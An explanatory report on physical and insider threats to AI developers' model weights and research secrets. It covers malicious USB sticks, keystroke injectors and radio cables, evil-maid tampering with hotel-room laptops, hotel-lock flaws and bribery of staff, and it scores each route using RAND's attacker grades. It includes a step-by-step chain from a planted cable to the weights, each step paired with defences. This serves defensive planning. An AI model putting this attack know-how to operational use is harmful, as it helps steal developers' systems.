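# Physical and Insider Attacks on AI Systems: Malicious Devices, Hotel-Room Access and Bribery of Staff

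## What is being protected, and from whom

Physical and insider attacks on AI systems are attempts to steal or spy on an AI developer's work through its equipment, premises or staff rather than over the internet. An attacker might leave a doctored USB device where an engineer will plug it in, tamper with a laptop in a hotel room while its owner is out, or bribe someone who already has access. Intelligence services and industrial spies used such methods long before language models existed. AI companies interest them now because a few files can hold most of the value of a project that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

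Those files contain model weights. An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots is a mathematical function with a fixed structure (its architecture) and a vast quantity of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve its outputs. The weights are the final values of those numbers, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. To run the model, a computer loads the weights into the memory of suitable chips and does arithmetic with them. This doesn't involve the developer, so a stolen copy works just as well on the thief's machines.

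Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one, according to figures in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word). Besides computing power, the thief needs to know the model's architecture, but many more employees know it than have access to the weights, and the structure of the weights may reveal it anyway.

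*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists the developer's lead over its rivals and its safeguards among the losses when a model is stolen. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of this with a copy on someone else's servers, and whoever holds the copy can retrain it to stop refusing. The developer also cannot get the copy back.

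### Where the copies are

A frontier developer, one whose models are among the most capable of their time, has many copies of its model weights to guard. Training runs on clusters of thousands of chips, and the software periodically saves a snapshot of the weights, called a checkpoint, so that a crash does not erase weeks of work. A late checkpoint may be almost as good as the finished model. Researchers load trained models to study and adjust them. Inference servers, which answer users' requests, hold the weights in memory wherever the company offers the service, and some customers run a model on their own premises. There are also backups and forgotten copies made for experiments.

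RAND treats stray, less secure copies of model weights as a separate route of attack. Even its second-lowest security level requires a company to keep weights only on servers, never on employees' own devices, so a company with looser practices may well have some on laptops. Unreleased models are targets too. *Securing AI Model Weights* includes internal deployment among the settings that need protection, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) estimates that an internal model is about as hard to steal as a public one, or possibly harder.

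### Credentials and know-how

At a company that keeps its weights on servers, a travelling engineer's laptop is valuable to an attacker mainly for its credentials, such as passwords, login tokens, encryption keys and perhaps a session that is still open. An attacker can use these to act as the engineer and look for ways to gain more access. Encrypting the weights does not change this much, because an attacker who gets the key can decrypt them. Many physical attacks therefore aim to steal credentials, or to gain a foothold (a first point of control inside the company's systems) from which to collect them.

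*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's sequel to the study of weights, defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. It cites an estimate that better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen insight gives the thief nothing to run but can improve every model they train afterwards, provided they have the chips, data and engineers to use it. A thief without these can sell the insight to someone who has them. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication would have gained a lasting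 advantage.

The difference matters a good deal for physical security because frontier weights fill terabytes, while an important training trick may fit into a few sentences. A hidden camera that would be nearly useless for stealing weights directly can be enough to capture an insight. Participants in the workshop behind the 2026 study pointed out that such a trick could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six routes specific to insights. Five involve watching, listening or talking: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, former employees, and elicitation (drawing information out of people in conversation). The sixth is poisoning a model's training data so that the model itself leaks secrets.

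### Grades of attacker and grades of defence

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5. The grades describe an operation's resources, so the same intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another.

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
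| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, with skills that include human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
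| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top priorities of the most capable states |

OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate, but already has access to sensitive systems. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* groups the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same, even though the measures only partly overlap.

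The security levels, SL1 to SL5, mirror this scale. An SL3 system, for example, can likely thwart OC3 attackers, and higher levels impose tighter limits on people, devices and connections. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, that one could "plausibly" say such a system would stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it judged that no company could yet build one. Work towards that level continues, for instance in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* of May 2026. The threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, so a company could meet every SL2 requirement and still have no defence designed against a bribed employee.

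### The routes, and what the scores measure

To find out how weights might be stolen, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff of frontier AI companies, and the others included national-security officials, industry security specialists and two experts on insider threats. The researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or routes an attacker could use to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. They included a route if there was evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

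Seven of the 38 involve unauthorised physical access, and five involve human intelligence, the recruitment or manipulation of people. The table gives the experts' feasibility scores for these twelve. Its last three rows come from a related category, nontrivial access to data or networks, which includes bugging and attacks on isolated computers.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
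| Physical: direct access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Physical: planting malicious portable devices | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Physical: reaching devices away from the company's premises | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical: evasion of physical access controls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical: penetration of hardware security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical: armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
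| Physical: military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Human: bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human: extortion | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Human: candidate placement (getting an agent hired) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Human: leverage over the organisation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Human: access the organisation has approved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Data and networks: digital access to air-gapped networks | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
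| Data and networks: side channels (leaked signals) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Data and networks: eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The following sections cover physical attacks, bugging and air gaps, and attacks that work through individuals, especially bribery. They discuss only briefly leverage over a whole company and access that the company itself has granted. They leave out armed break-ins and military takeovers, which are contests of force.

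A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20 percent, and each further point adds another 20, so 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND assumes that the target is an average technology company with roughly SL1 defences. If an attack route consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the target has that defence too. The estimates account for the attacker's willingness to take the risk as well as the ability to succeed. The OC3 score is for whichever member of that mixed group is best at the attack in question.

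An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if it does not complete the theft. A 4 for bribery therefore means that a crime syndicate has a 60 to 80 percent chance of getting such help from a bribe, not of stealing the model. If a theft needed three independent steps, each with a 70 percent chance of success, it would succeed about one time in three. Each score also describes a single operation, so repeated attempts raise the chance of success. An attack with a 30 percent chance would succeed at least once in five independent attempts about 83 percent of the time, and RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year.

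Even with those cautions, the table shows some patterns. Planting malicious portable devices is the only one of the fifteen routes that scores above 1 for amateurs and lone professionals; the others require money, an organisation or an insider. Bribery and extortion rise from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3, probably because budgets reach $1 million at OC3 and insiders themselves enter the scale there. Nine routes in RAND's full table (eight according to RAND's text) score 1 for everyone up to OC3 and higher for states. Six of the nine are on the physical and human lists, and a company that has planned only for criminals will have had little reason to think about those six.

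The individual scores are rough averages, which the researchers describe as a "center of mass" of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking. Their answers varied widely on physical access, human intelligence, supply chains and the data-and-network category, most of all on side channels, and they differed more about states than about lesser attackers. The scores most relevant to this report are therefore also the least certain, and a one-point difference between two of them should carry little weight. The experts did generally agree that insiders are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort, though this doesn't establish how often insiders actually steal.

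### The public record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That still appears to be true as of early December 2026.

According to RAND, at least one and perhaps two models that ranked among the best of their day have leaked irretrievably. Meta had shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers when a copy appeared online in March 2023. In January 2024, the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models. The LLaMA leak shows how little control a developer keeps once other people legitimately hold a copy, though neither leak was the kind of burglary or espionage that worries security planners.

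Insiders have stolen other kinds of AI secrets. In January 2026 the US Justice Department announced the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the trial evidence, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on Google's AI technology between about May 2022 and April 2023, while still an employee, and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. The material consisted of documents, so it was closer to algorithmic insights than to weights.

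Distillation, which often appears in the same news stories, means training one model on the outputs of another, without stealing a file. *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes Anthropic's allegation that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes because its study covers mimicking a model as well as copying it. But distillation leaves the weights where they are, so locks, guards and staff vetting do little to prevent it.

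The lack of confirmed thefts is limited reassurance, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner finds nothing missing. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go on for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national-security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Victims also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that no one has stolen a frontier model to publish or sell it, since a model offered openly would attract attention within days, as LLaMA did. But a state could run a stolen model on its own machines, for its own purposes, without giving the victim or the public any sign of it.

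## Malicious USB devices and cables

RAND's scores indicate that even amateurs have some chance of success with malicious portable devices. The equipment is cheap, and the attacker can leave it to an employee to carry the device inside and plug it in. The attack also exploits a basic feature of USB, the standard that connects keyboards, drives, phones and chargers to computers.

### Why computers accept USB devices

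When someone plugs in a USB device, the computer reads a set of descriptors from it. These short records give identification numbers for the maker and model, and the type of device, such as storage, keyboard, camera or network adapter. The operating system then loads the driver, the software for that type of device, usually within seconds and without the user's approval. It normally does not check whether the descriptors are accurate. If a device that looks like a memory stick has the descriptors of a keyboard, the computer treats it as a keyboard and accepts its keystrokes as if the user had typed them.

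Operating systems have traditionally accepted any keyboard immediately, because someone setting up a desktop computer needs a working keyboard before they can approve anything.

SRLabs' *USB peripherals can turn against their users* (2014), a summary of research by the German firm Security Research Labs, attributes the risk to the versatility that made USB popular. Because so many kinds of device share one connector, a device can turn into a different and more powerful kind without the user noticing. It can also have several sets of descriptors and switch between them. SC Magazine's *Black Hat 2014* (2014) quotes Karsten Nohl, one of the firm's researchers, as saying that a device can "deregister and register again as a different device". A quick look at what a stick does when first plugged in is therefore a weak test of whether it is safe. The connector also carries both power and data,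 so a person who only wants to charge a phone usually makes a data connection too.

### What each kind of device can do

The oldest kind of malicious USB device is a memory stick with malware among its files. Windows used to run programs from a newly inserted stick automatically, but it no longer does, according to *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, a 2016 paper by Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues. The attacker now needs either someone to open a file or a flaw in the software that handles the stick's contents. For example, many computers generate previews of files as soon as a stick goes in, and in 2013 a flaw in the drawing program SketchUp allowed malicious code to run at that stage. The victim sees a normal stick with normal-looking files, perhaps including a document that turns out to be blank. Antivirus software handles this device better than any other in this section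 because there are files to scan.

A keystroke-injection device looks like a memory stick but registers as a keyboard and types commands that the attacker has prepared, so no one has to open a file. The American company Hak5 sells such devices to security testers, and its product page, *USB Rubber Ducky*, advertises attacks that need only "a few seconds of physical access". A reseller's page, Lab401's *Rubber Ducky*, gives the typing speed as more than 1,000 words a minute. At that speed, fifty words of commands would take about three seconds. The victim might see a window flash open and shut, and might wonder why the memory stick shows no files.

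The device can do only what a keyboard can, though. Its commands run with the rights of the logged-in user, so they cannot install software or read files unless that user could. If the screen is locked, they go into the password box and do nothing. A simple injector also cannot see the screen, so a window in an unexpected place can disrupt the sequence. According to RAND, such a drive gives an attacker code execution but not necessarily exfiltration. To exfiltrate data, the commands have to make the computer send it over a network, usually by fetching further malware. The company's network defences may be able to stop this traffic.

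In 2014, Nohl and a colleague, Jakob Lell, showed that an attacker could produce similar effects with an ordinary device by altering its firmware, the built-in software that runs on its controller chip. They called the technique BadUSB. Many common controller chips, including those in memory sticks, had no protection against reprogramming. According to SRLabs, a reprogrammed stick could act as a keyboard, or it could act as a network adapter and change where the computer looks up internet addresses, diverting traffic to servers the attacker chooses. It could also detect that the computer was starting up and load a small virus before the operating system.

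Altered firmware is harder to find than a malicious file because malware scanners cannot read the firmware on USB devices. The stick can still store files normally, and the only visible sign may be a brief notice that the computer has found new hardware. An infected computer can also infect the controller chips of other devices attached to it. Reinstalling the operating system, the usual response to stubborn malware, may not help because the installation stick or the built-in webcam may also be infected. SRLabs concluded that an infected computer and its USB devices "can never be trusted again".

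That conclusion went further than the demonstration supported. Nohl told SecurityWeek that the pair had carried out the attacks on one type of USB 2 chip, one type of USB 3 chip and Android phones. He said reverse engineering and reprogramming the two chips had taken three months. Whether and how a device can be altered depends on its controller. An attacker who only wants to inject keystrokes can buy a purpose-built device instead. BadUSB is more useful to an attacker who wants a device that works normally, or who wants to infect one the victim already owns and trusts.

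The cable with a hidden chip and radio may be the hardest of these devices for an employee to suspect. It charges a phone and carries data like any other cable, but the chip inside one of its plugs can also act as a keyboard. iFixit's *O.MG Cable*, a page on an electronics repair website, describes a Wi-Fi chip that creates its own hotspot, through which an attacker can make the cable run malicious code. The attacker can therefore choose when to attack, retry after a failure and change the commands for as long as the cable stays in use. The attacker's radio connection to the cable also bypasses the company's firewall.

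A Wi-Fi hotspot has a limited range, so a person or device has to be close enough to connect to it. The injected commands have only the user's rights. A radio link is also far better suited to stealing passwords than model weights, because transferring one terabyte would take more than eleven days even at a steady megabyte per second. The victim might notice an unfamiliar Wi-Fi network or a notification about a new keyboard, but probably nothing else.

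### What the devices cost

In 2024 RAND put the price of a keystroke-injection drive at $80 and a remote-control cable at $180. Hak5, which makes the drive, listed it at $100 in April 2026 in *Everything in stock*, its shop's product list, and at $79.99 in May on the drive's own page. In September Lab401 was asking €150 for an updated edition. iFixit gives a starting price of $120 for the basic version of the cable.

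All of these cost well under the $1,000 budget that defines the lowest grade of attacker. Hak5's *O.MG Cable* compares the product with COTTONMOUTH-I, a US National Security Agency device, and says that a cable like this previously cost $20,000. Hak5 has an interest in that comparison, but hobbyists can now afford a type of equipment that used to belong to intelligence agencies. The devices don't provide knowledge of the target's systems, however, and an amateur who gets a command to run on one laptop may have little idea what to do next. This may partly explain why the experts' score for amateurs is still only 2.

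### How they reach a port

An attacker can leave devices where staff will find them. RAND mentions offices, car parks and lifts as typical places, and says that attackers sometimes add a company logo or an employee's name so that a device seems to belong there. Security testers have long shared anecdotes about how well this works, and Tischer, Durumeric and their colleagues set out to measure it.

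In late April 2015 the researchers left 297 memory sticks in 30 places on the University of Illinois campus at Urbana-Champaign. The places were car parks, corridors, teaching rooms, common areas and outdoor paths. Some sticks had no label, some had keys attached, and some carried a return address. Others were labelled "confidential" or as exam solutions. Every file was really a web page that ran no code on the computer but loaded an image from the researchers' server, so they could tell when someone opened it on a computer connected to the internet. The page explained the study and offered $10 for answering a survey.

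People took 290 of the sticks and opened files on 135. Tischer and colleagues therefore put the success rate between 45 percent, if only those 135 were plugged in, and 98 percent, if all 290 were. (A blog post by one of the team, Bursztein (2016), gives 48 percent for the lower figure, which doesn't match the paper's counts.) The upper limit is too high, because people returned 54 sticks and the team counted 36 of those as never connected. Subtracting them lowers the maximum to about 86 percent.

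The relevant end of the range depends on the device. An injector works as soon as someone plugs it in, so 45 percent would be a minimum. For a stick with infected files, 45 percent is closer to the real figure but may be too high, because someone who opens what looks like a document may not let a program run.

The attack was also fast. The first report of an opened file came less than six minutes after the team had dropped the stick, and the median delay was 6.9 hours. Place, time of day and tempting labels made no significant difference to the share of sticks opened. People opened files on half of the sticks with "confidential" or exam labels and on 45 percent of the unlabelled ones. The rate was lowest, at 29 percent, for sticks with a return address. The difference from unlabelled sticks was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), but it fits what finders said about their motives. Of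 the 62 people who gave valid answers to the survey, 68 percent said they had wanted to return the stick and 18 percent said they were curious. The paper acknowledges that people who have just learned they were tricked may describe their motives too favourably. On the sticks with personal contents, 14 of the 33 finders who agreed to share their data opened the owner's CV first, and 13 opened the holiday photographs first.

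About two-thirds of respondents had taken no precautions, and those the others took were mostly poor. Ten had scanned the files with antivirus software, which would not have found an injector. Five had used a computer they were willing to sacrifice, and one of them explained that the computer belonged to the university. That answer should worry employers, because a machine that an employee considers expendable may be connected to the company's network.

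The 45 percent figure is not a reliable estimate for an AI company, because most of the respondents were students, and an engineer with security training may behave differently. Tischer and colleagues cite earlier tests with rates from 17 percent, in a study of 200 sticks left in public places in four cities, to 75 percent, in an informal test. But an attacker doesn't need a high rate. If each stick had a one-in-ten chance of success, independent of the others, twenty sticks would give an 88 percent chance of at least one success. Leaving more sticks also makes it more likely that someone will report them. The Illinois experiment largely succeeded even though someone posted on Reddit on the second day about finding several sticks, and a person who claimed to work in IT later warned others not to plug them in.

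Attackers also send malicious USB devices by post. The FBI warned American companies in 2020, and again in January 2022, that a criminal group known as FIN7 was mailing them such devices. The packages in the later warning imitated either the US health department, with a letter about COVID-19 guidelines, or Amazon, with a gift box and a counterfeit gift card. The devices looked like memory sticks, but computers recognised them as keyboards. Posting a device lets attackers choose which company receives it, and the letter gives the recipient a reason to plug it in that a stick left on the pavement does not.

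Gifts work in much the same way. In 2013 two Italian newspapers, *Corriere della Sera* and *La Stampa*, reported that delegates to the G20 summit in St Petersburg had received memory sticks and phone-charging cables that could steal data. Russia denied it. Conference stands also give away memory sticks and chargers in large numbers, and refusing one from a host or business partner can feel rude.

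A visitor who has a few seconds beside an unlocked computer can plug in a malicious device without persuading anyone else to do it. Visitors can also leave a malicious cable behind. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study of model weights, said he could "guarantee" that a malicious cable left on a technology company's cable shelf would end up in a computer. His interviewer admitted that she would use a cable she found in a hallway. Nevo also said he had seen no reports of attackers using such cables. His guarantee is an expert's judgement, and nobody has tested it as the Illinois team tested USB sticks.

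### The 2008 infection of US military networks

In the best-known case of an infected USB stick, malware called agent.btz spread through US military networks, including classified ones, in 2008. It copied itself onto removable drives and from them to other computers. RAND says the malware came from a USB device found in a car park on a base in the Middle East, though such stories can be uncertain. RAND also credits the episode with leading to the creation of US Cyber Command.

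Other accounts differ on how it got in. William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 that someone had inserted an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive. He did not mention a car park. The *Washington Post* reported in 2011 that investigators thought it likely that someone serving in Afghanistan had used a drive in an infected computer at an internet café and then in a military one. People involved in the clean-up had told *Wired* that they doubted a foreign government was behind it.

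The disagreement matters to a company choosing its defences. Training staff not to plug in unfamiliar USB sticks might have prevented the infection if the car-park story is right, but it would not have helped if the café story is right, because the stick belonged to the person who plugged it in. In November 2008 the Pentagon banned removable drives altogether, which covered both possibilities, and it relaxed the ban in 2010.

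### Which defences stop which devices

The table shows what common defences do against each kind of device, assuming that staff use them properly.

| Defence | Stick with infected files | Keystroke injector | Altered firmware | Cable with radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ports fully disabled | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| USB storage blocked, other devices allowed | Stops it | No effect | Stops only its use as storage | No effect |
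| List of approved devices | Stops unknown sticks | Stops it unless it copies an approved device | Same weakness | Same weakness |
| Prompt for new keyboards | No effect | Stops it if the user refuses | Stops keyboard attacks if the user refuses | Stops it if the user refuses |
| Company-issued cables only | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it unless someone swaps the cable |
| Charge-only adapter | Of no use with a stick | Of no use with an injector | Protects while charging a device | Stops the cable's keystrokes |
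| Alert when a device connects | May reveal it | May reveal it, often too late | May reveal it | May reveal it, often too late |

Disabling USB ports gives the most complete protection but is the least convenient option, because desktop computers need a keyboard and many laptops charge through USB. A company can allow a port to carry power and block data, but a block enforced only by the operating system does not work until that system is running. SRLabs suggests guarding against attacks during start-up by setting a password on the computer's built-in start-up settings and allowing it to start only from its own hard drive.

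Many companies block only storage devices, often to stop employees copying files. This doesn't stop an injector, which has no storage to block. A list of approved devices covers more, but it usually relies on the identification numbers in the descriptors, which the device itself supplies. SRLabs says that attackers can easily get past generic lists. Attackers still have to learn which devices the company allows, so scattering identical sticks in a car park is less likely to succeed.

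Since 2022, Apple's newer laptops have by default asked the user's permission before a new USB accessory can exchange data. This prompt is weak against a memory stick left for someone to find, because a person who picks it up to look for its owner wants it to work and will probably click "allow". The prompt is more useful against a malicious cable, because people don't expect a charging cable to trigger a permission request. It would help more if it named the type of device, because someone who had plugged in an apparent memory stick could then see that the computer had detected a keyboard.

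Charge-only adapters leave the data contacts unconnected, so only power gets through. They are simple and effective for charging, but people who need to move files will take them off. FabToLab's seller's page, *MALICIOUS CABLE DETECTOR BY O.MG*, describes a device that examines a cable's behaviour 200,000 times a second and can also block data, but a company would want an independent test before relying on it. Company-issued cables take less effort, provided that they come from a supplier the company trusts and that staff collect them from a person or a locked cupboard, since anyone can add a cable to an open shelf.

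A keystroke injector usually finishes running its commands before an analyst can read the alert about a new keyboard. SRLabs adds that an attack may look just like someone plugging in a new device, which happens all day in a large office. A new keyboard that opens a command window within a second of connecting is much more suspicious, and software can cut off the computer's network connection without waiting for an analyst. Even a late alert is useful, because the injection is usually only the start of an intrusion that may take weeks.

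RAND's SL2 calls for training staff never to plug in an untrusted device or cable. SL3 requires companies to enforce such rules in software wherever feasible, for example by disabling USB ports for devices that are not approved. It also calls for thorough, routine searches of the premises for unauthorised devices, perhaps monthly. The Illinois results are a good argument for the higher standard, because most people there meant well, and a rule that relies on everyone remembering it will eventually fail. Training is still worthwhile, though. Most of the people who returned sticks to the researchers were lost-property contacts or IT staff, so an obvious place to hand in found devices would give well-meaning staff a safe alternative to plugging them in.

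### From a researcher's desk towards the weights

Suppose an attacker wants the weights of an unreleased model and chooses a cable with a hidden radio. The company keeps the weights on servers, and the researcher who will use the cable can run experiments on the model. Each step in this example relies on a mechanism or control described above or in RAND's study.

1. A visitor leaves the cable on a shelf in the office. Escorting visitors could prevent this, and so could issuing cables from a locked cupboard. A search for unauthorised devices might find the cable later, although the searchers would have to test cables and not just look at them.

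2. The researcher takes the cable and connects a phone to a workstation to charge it. A charge-only adapter or a wall charger would end the attack here, since the chip would have power but no data connection to the computer.

3. The chip registers as a keyboard. A list of approved devices may reject it. A prompt may make the researcher suspicious, and a report to the security team at this point would be worth more than the lost cable, because it would reveal that someone is targeting the company.

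4. The attacker, within radio range, sends commands. A locked screen defeats them, so the attacker needs a moment when the researcher is logged in but not looking. If the researcher's account cannot install software and the computer runs only approved programs, the commands may achieve little. Monitoring software may also notice the new keyboard's strange behaviour.

5. The commands fetch malware, which gives the attacker a lasting foothold that no longer depends on the cable. The malware has to communicate with the outside world, probably through the company's network. Filters that allow connections only to known services can block it, and network monitoring can expose it.

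6. The attacker uses the researcher's access to reach the servers. Checks on the device and its location are little help, because the requests come from the right computer on the right network. Hardware security keys are better. SL2 requires staff to confirm their identity with one for every sensitive action, or at least once more than a short time, such as 60 seconds, has passed since the last confirmation. Malware cannot press a button on a physical key, though it can try to act just after the researcher has done so.

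7. The attacker tries to copy the weights. If the researcher can read the files directly, little now stands in the way except monitoring of large transfers. At SL3 the researcher would have no such access. Staff would work with the weights through restricted software, or on machines that limit how much data can leave, and an authorised copy would need approval from several people. RAND notes that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from outsiders who have taken over an employee's computer, and here the attacker is no better placed than the researcher would be if someone had bribed them.

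## Laptops in hotel rooms, at home and at borders

An attacker can wait for staff to take a laptop or phone out of the office, whereas a malicious cable is useful only once someone has carried it in.

A laptop in a hotel room lacks the protections an office may have, such as guards, badge readers, visitor logs and colleagues who would notice a stranger at someone's desk. In the scores given earlier, crime syndicates and insiders score 3 both against devices elsewhere and against sensitive systems they reach directly, while both grades of state operation score a point higher against devices elsewhere. One point is well within the uncertainty of the scores, but the direction is plausible. RAND notes that physical crime often carries heavier penalties than hacking and a higher risk of arrest. If a place is easy to break into, though, a capable attacker can anonymously hire local criminals at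 almost no risk. Of more than 20,000 American data breaches in public government records, almost 12 percent had some physical element, although those records may define "physical" more broadly than RAND does.

A researcher's laptop may hold algorithmic insights as well as credentials. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers' code is stored on developers' hard drives, so a copied drive could be valuable even if the attacker never enters the company's network.

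### Who can reach a device, and for how long

| Place | Who can reach the device | Time available | Likely pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel room | Staff, anyone with a staff key or a way past the lock, security services with the hotel's help | Often hours | Cleaning or repairs, or none if the guest is out |
| Home | Burglars, cleaners, tradespeople, guests | Minutes to hours, perhaps repeatedly | Work on the house, or a social visit |
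| Conference or café | Anyone nearby | Seconds to minutes | Asking to borrow a phone for an urgent call |
| Border | Officials | Minutes to hours, or longer if they keep the device | Security or customs inspection |

Hotel rooms suit an attacker who needs time. The hotel records the guest's name, room number and dates, and anyone can check a conference programme to see when a speaker will be on stage. According to RAND, capable attackers, including states, will have arrangements to access devices that guests leave in their rooms.

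An attacker who fails on one visit to an employee's home may get another chance. RAND mentions cleaners and plumbers, as well as guests and one-night stands, whom the employee has invited in and has no reason to watch. An employer has little say in who enters a private home, and an employee might reasonably object if it tried to control this.

Attackers have much less time at conferences and cafés, but they need only a few seconds to take a laptop or plug something into it. Some attacks there don't require touching the device. In an "evil twin" attack, for example, the attacker sets up a Wi-Fi network that looks like the venue's own and waits for people to join it.

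At a border, the owner usually knows that someone has taken the device. Officials can ask the owner to unlock it, and encryption doesn't protect the data once the owner does. A traveller who refuses may face a long delay or lose the device, and a foreigner may be refused entry. RAND says that states often get access to devices at airports under the guise of a security inspection. Only governments and people who can enlist their officials can use this route, so it matters little to a company worried about criminals. The company also gets some warning if the traveller reports what happened.

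### Theft, copying and tampering

A traveller whose laptop is stolen will notice and report it, and the company can then cancel the laptop's logins and keys. If the drive was encrypted and the laptop was switched off, the thief may have gained little more than the hardware. The company can't tell whether the thief wanted the data or planned to resell the laptop, so it has to assume the thief wanted the data.

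An attacker who copies the drive and leaves the laptop behind gives the owner no such warning. Nobody cancels the credentials, so they keep working until they expire or someone happens to change them. Even an encrypted copy may be worth keeping, because the attacker might learn the password later, for instance from a camera hidden in the room.

Tampering with a laptop can give an attacker more than the data on its drive at the time. In an evil-maid attack, named after the hotel employee who might carry it out, the attacker alters an unattended computer to capture its secrets when the owner next uses it. The owner then types the password, signs in to the company's systems and, at the end of the trip, carries the altered laptop past the guards into the office. Tampering is more likely to be discovered than copying the drive, which may leave no trace on the laptop, because altered hardware or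 software stays on the machine for an expert to find.

### How much a hotel lock is worth

Researchers have repeatedly found flaws that affect whole families of electronic hotel locks. In July 2012, software developer Cody Brocious showed at the Black Hat security conference that he could open locks made by Onity with about $50 worth of parts. He put the number of affected hotel rooms at 10 million. Pocket's *Inside an Epic Hotel Room Hacking Spree*, written by a journalist who had covered the discovery, reports that the first device was unreliable. The journalist and Brocious tried it at three New York hotels, and it opened a door at only one.

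Onity had no way to update the locks' software, so a proper repair meant a new circuit board in every lock. It asked hotels to pay $25 or more per lock, or at least $250 million for 10 million locks. Many hotels refused or did not know about the problem. Onity later sent out free plastic plugs as a stopgap. But some big chains began replacing the boards, including Hyatt, Marriott and IHG, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's *Hotel Lock Security Vulnerability is Reminder of Government’s Ambiguous Role*. Techdirt's *The Epic Crime Spree Unleashed By Onity's Ambivalence* reports that Onity and the hotel chains knew about the flaw before a long series of burglaries began, and mostly did nothing. Some vulnerable locks were still in use five years after the discovery, according to Consumerist's *Hacker Broke Into Hotel Rooms Electronically, Stole Customers’ Stuff* (2017).

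Criminals were using the Onity method within weeks. Aaron Cashatt, a burglar in Arizona, heard about it on television, found the published instructions and started robbing hotel rooms. He took towels and televisions at first, then guests' laptops and tablets, and later whole suitcases. There was no sign of forced entry, and the hotels at first suspected their own staff. Police estimated the total at 78 burglaries. Cashatt pleaded guilty to three and was sentenced to nine years in prison.

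RAND cites the Onity flaw as an example of evading physical access controls, and it gives every attacker below the level of a state the lowest score for that route. Cashatt had roughly the resources of an OC1 attacker, but his case doesn't contradict the scores, because RAND was rating the chance of getting closer to a company's model weights, not of opening a hotel door. Still, a published method can let someone use a difficult technique they could never have discovered.

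The research on Assa Abloy's Vision locks began with a stolen laptop. F-Secure's *Researchers Find Way to Create Master Keys to Hotels*, the Finnish security company's own 2018 account, describes the theft from a researcher's locked hotel room during a security conference in Berlin. The door showed no damage and the lock software had no record of an intruder, so the hotel dismissed the complaint. Two of the victim's fellow researchers, Tomi Tuominen and Timo Hirvonen, spent more than a decade of spare time working out how someone could have done it, and found a way to make a master key for an entire hotel. Their finding doesn't prove that the Berlin thief used the same method, or even that the room had a Vision lock.

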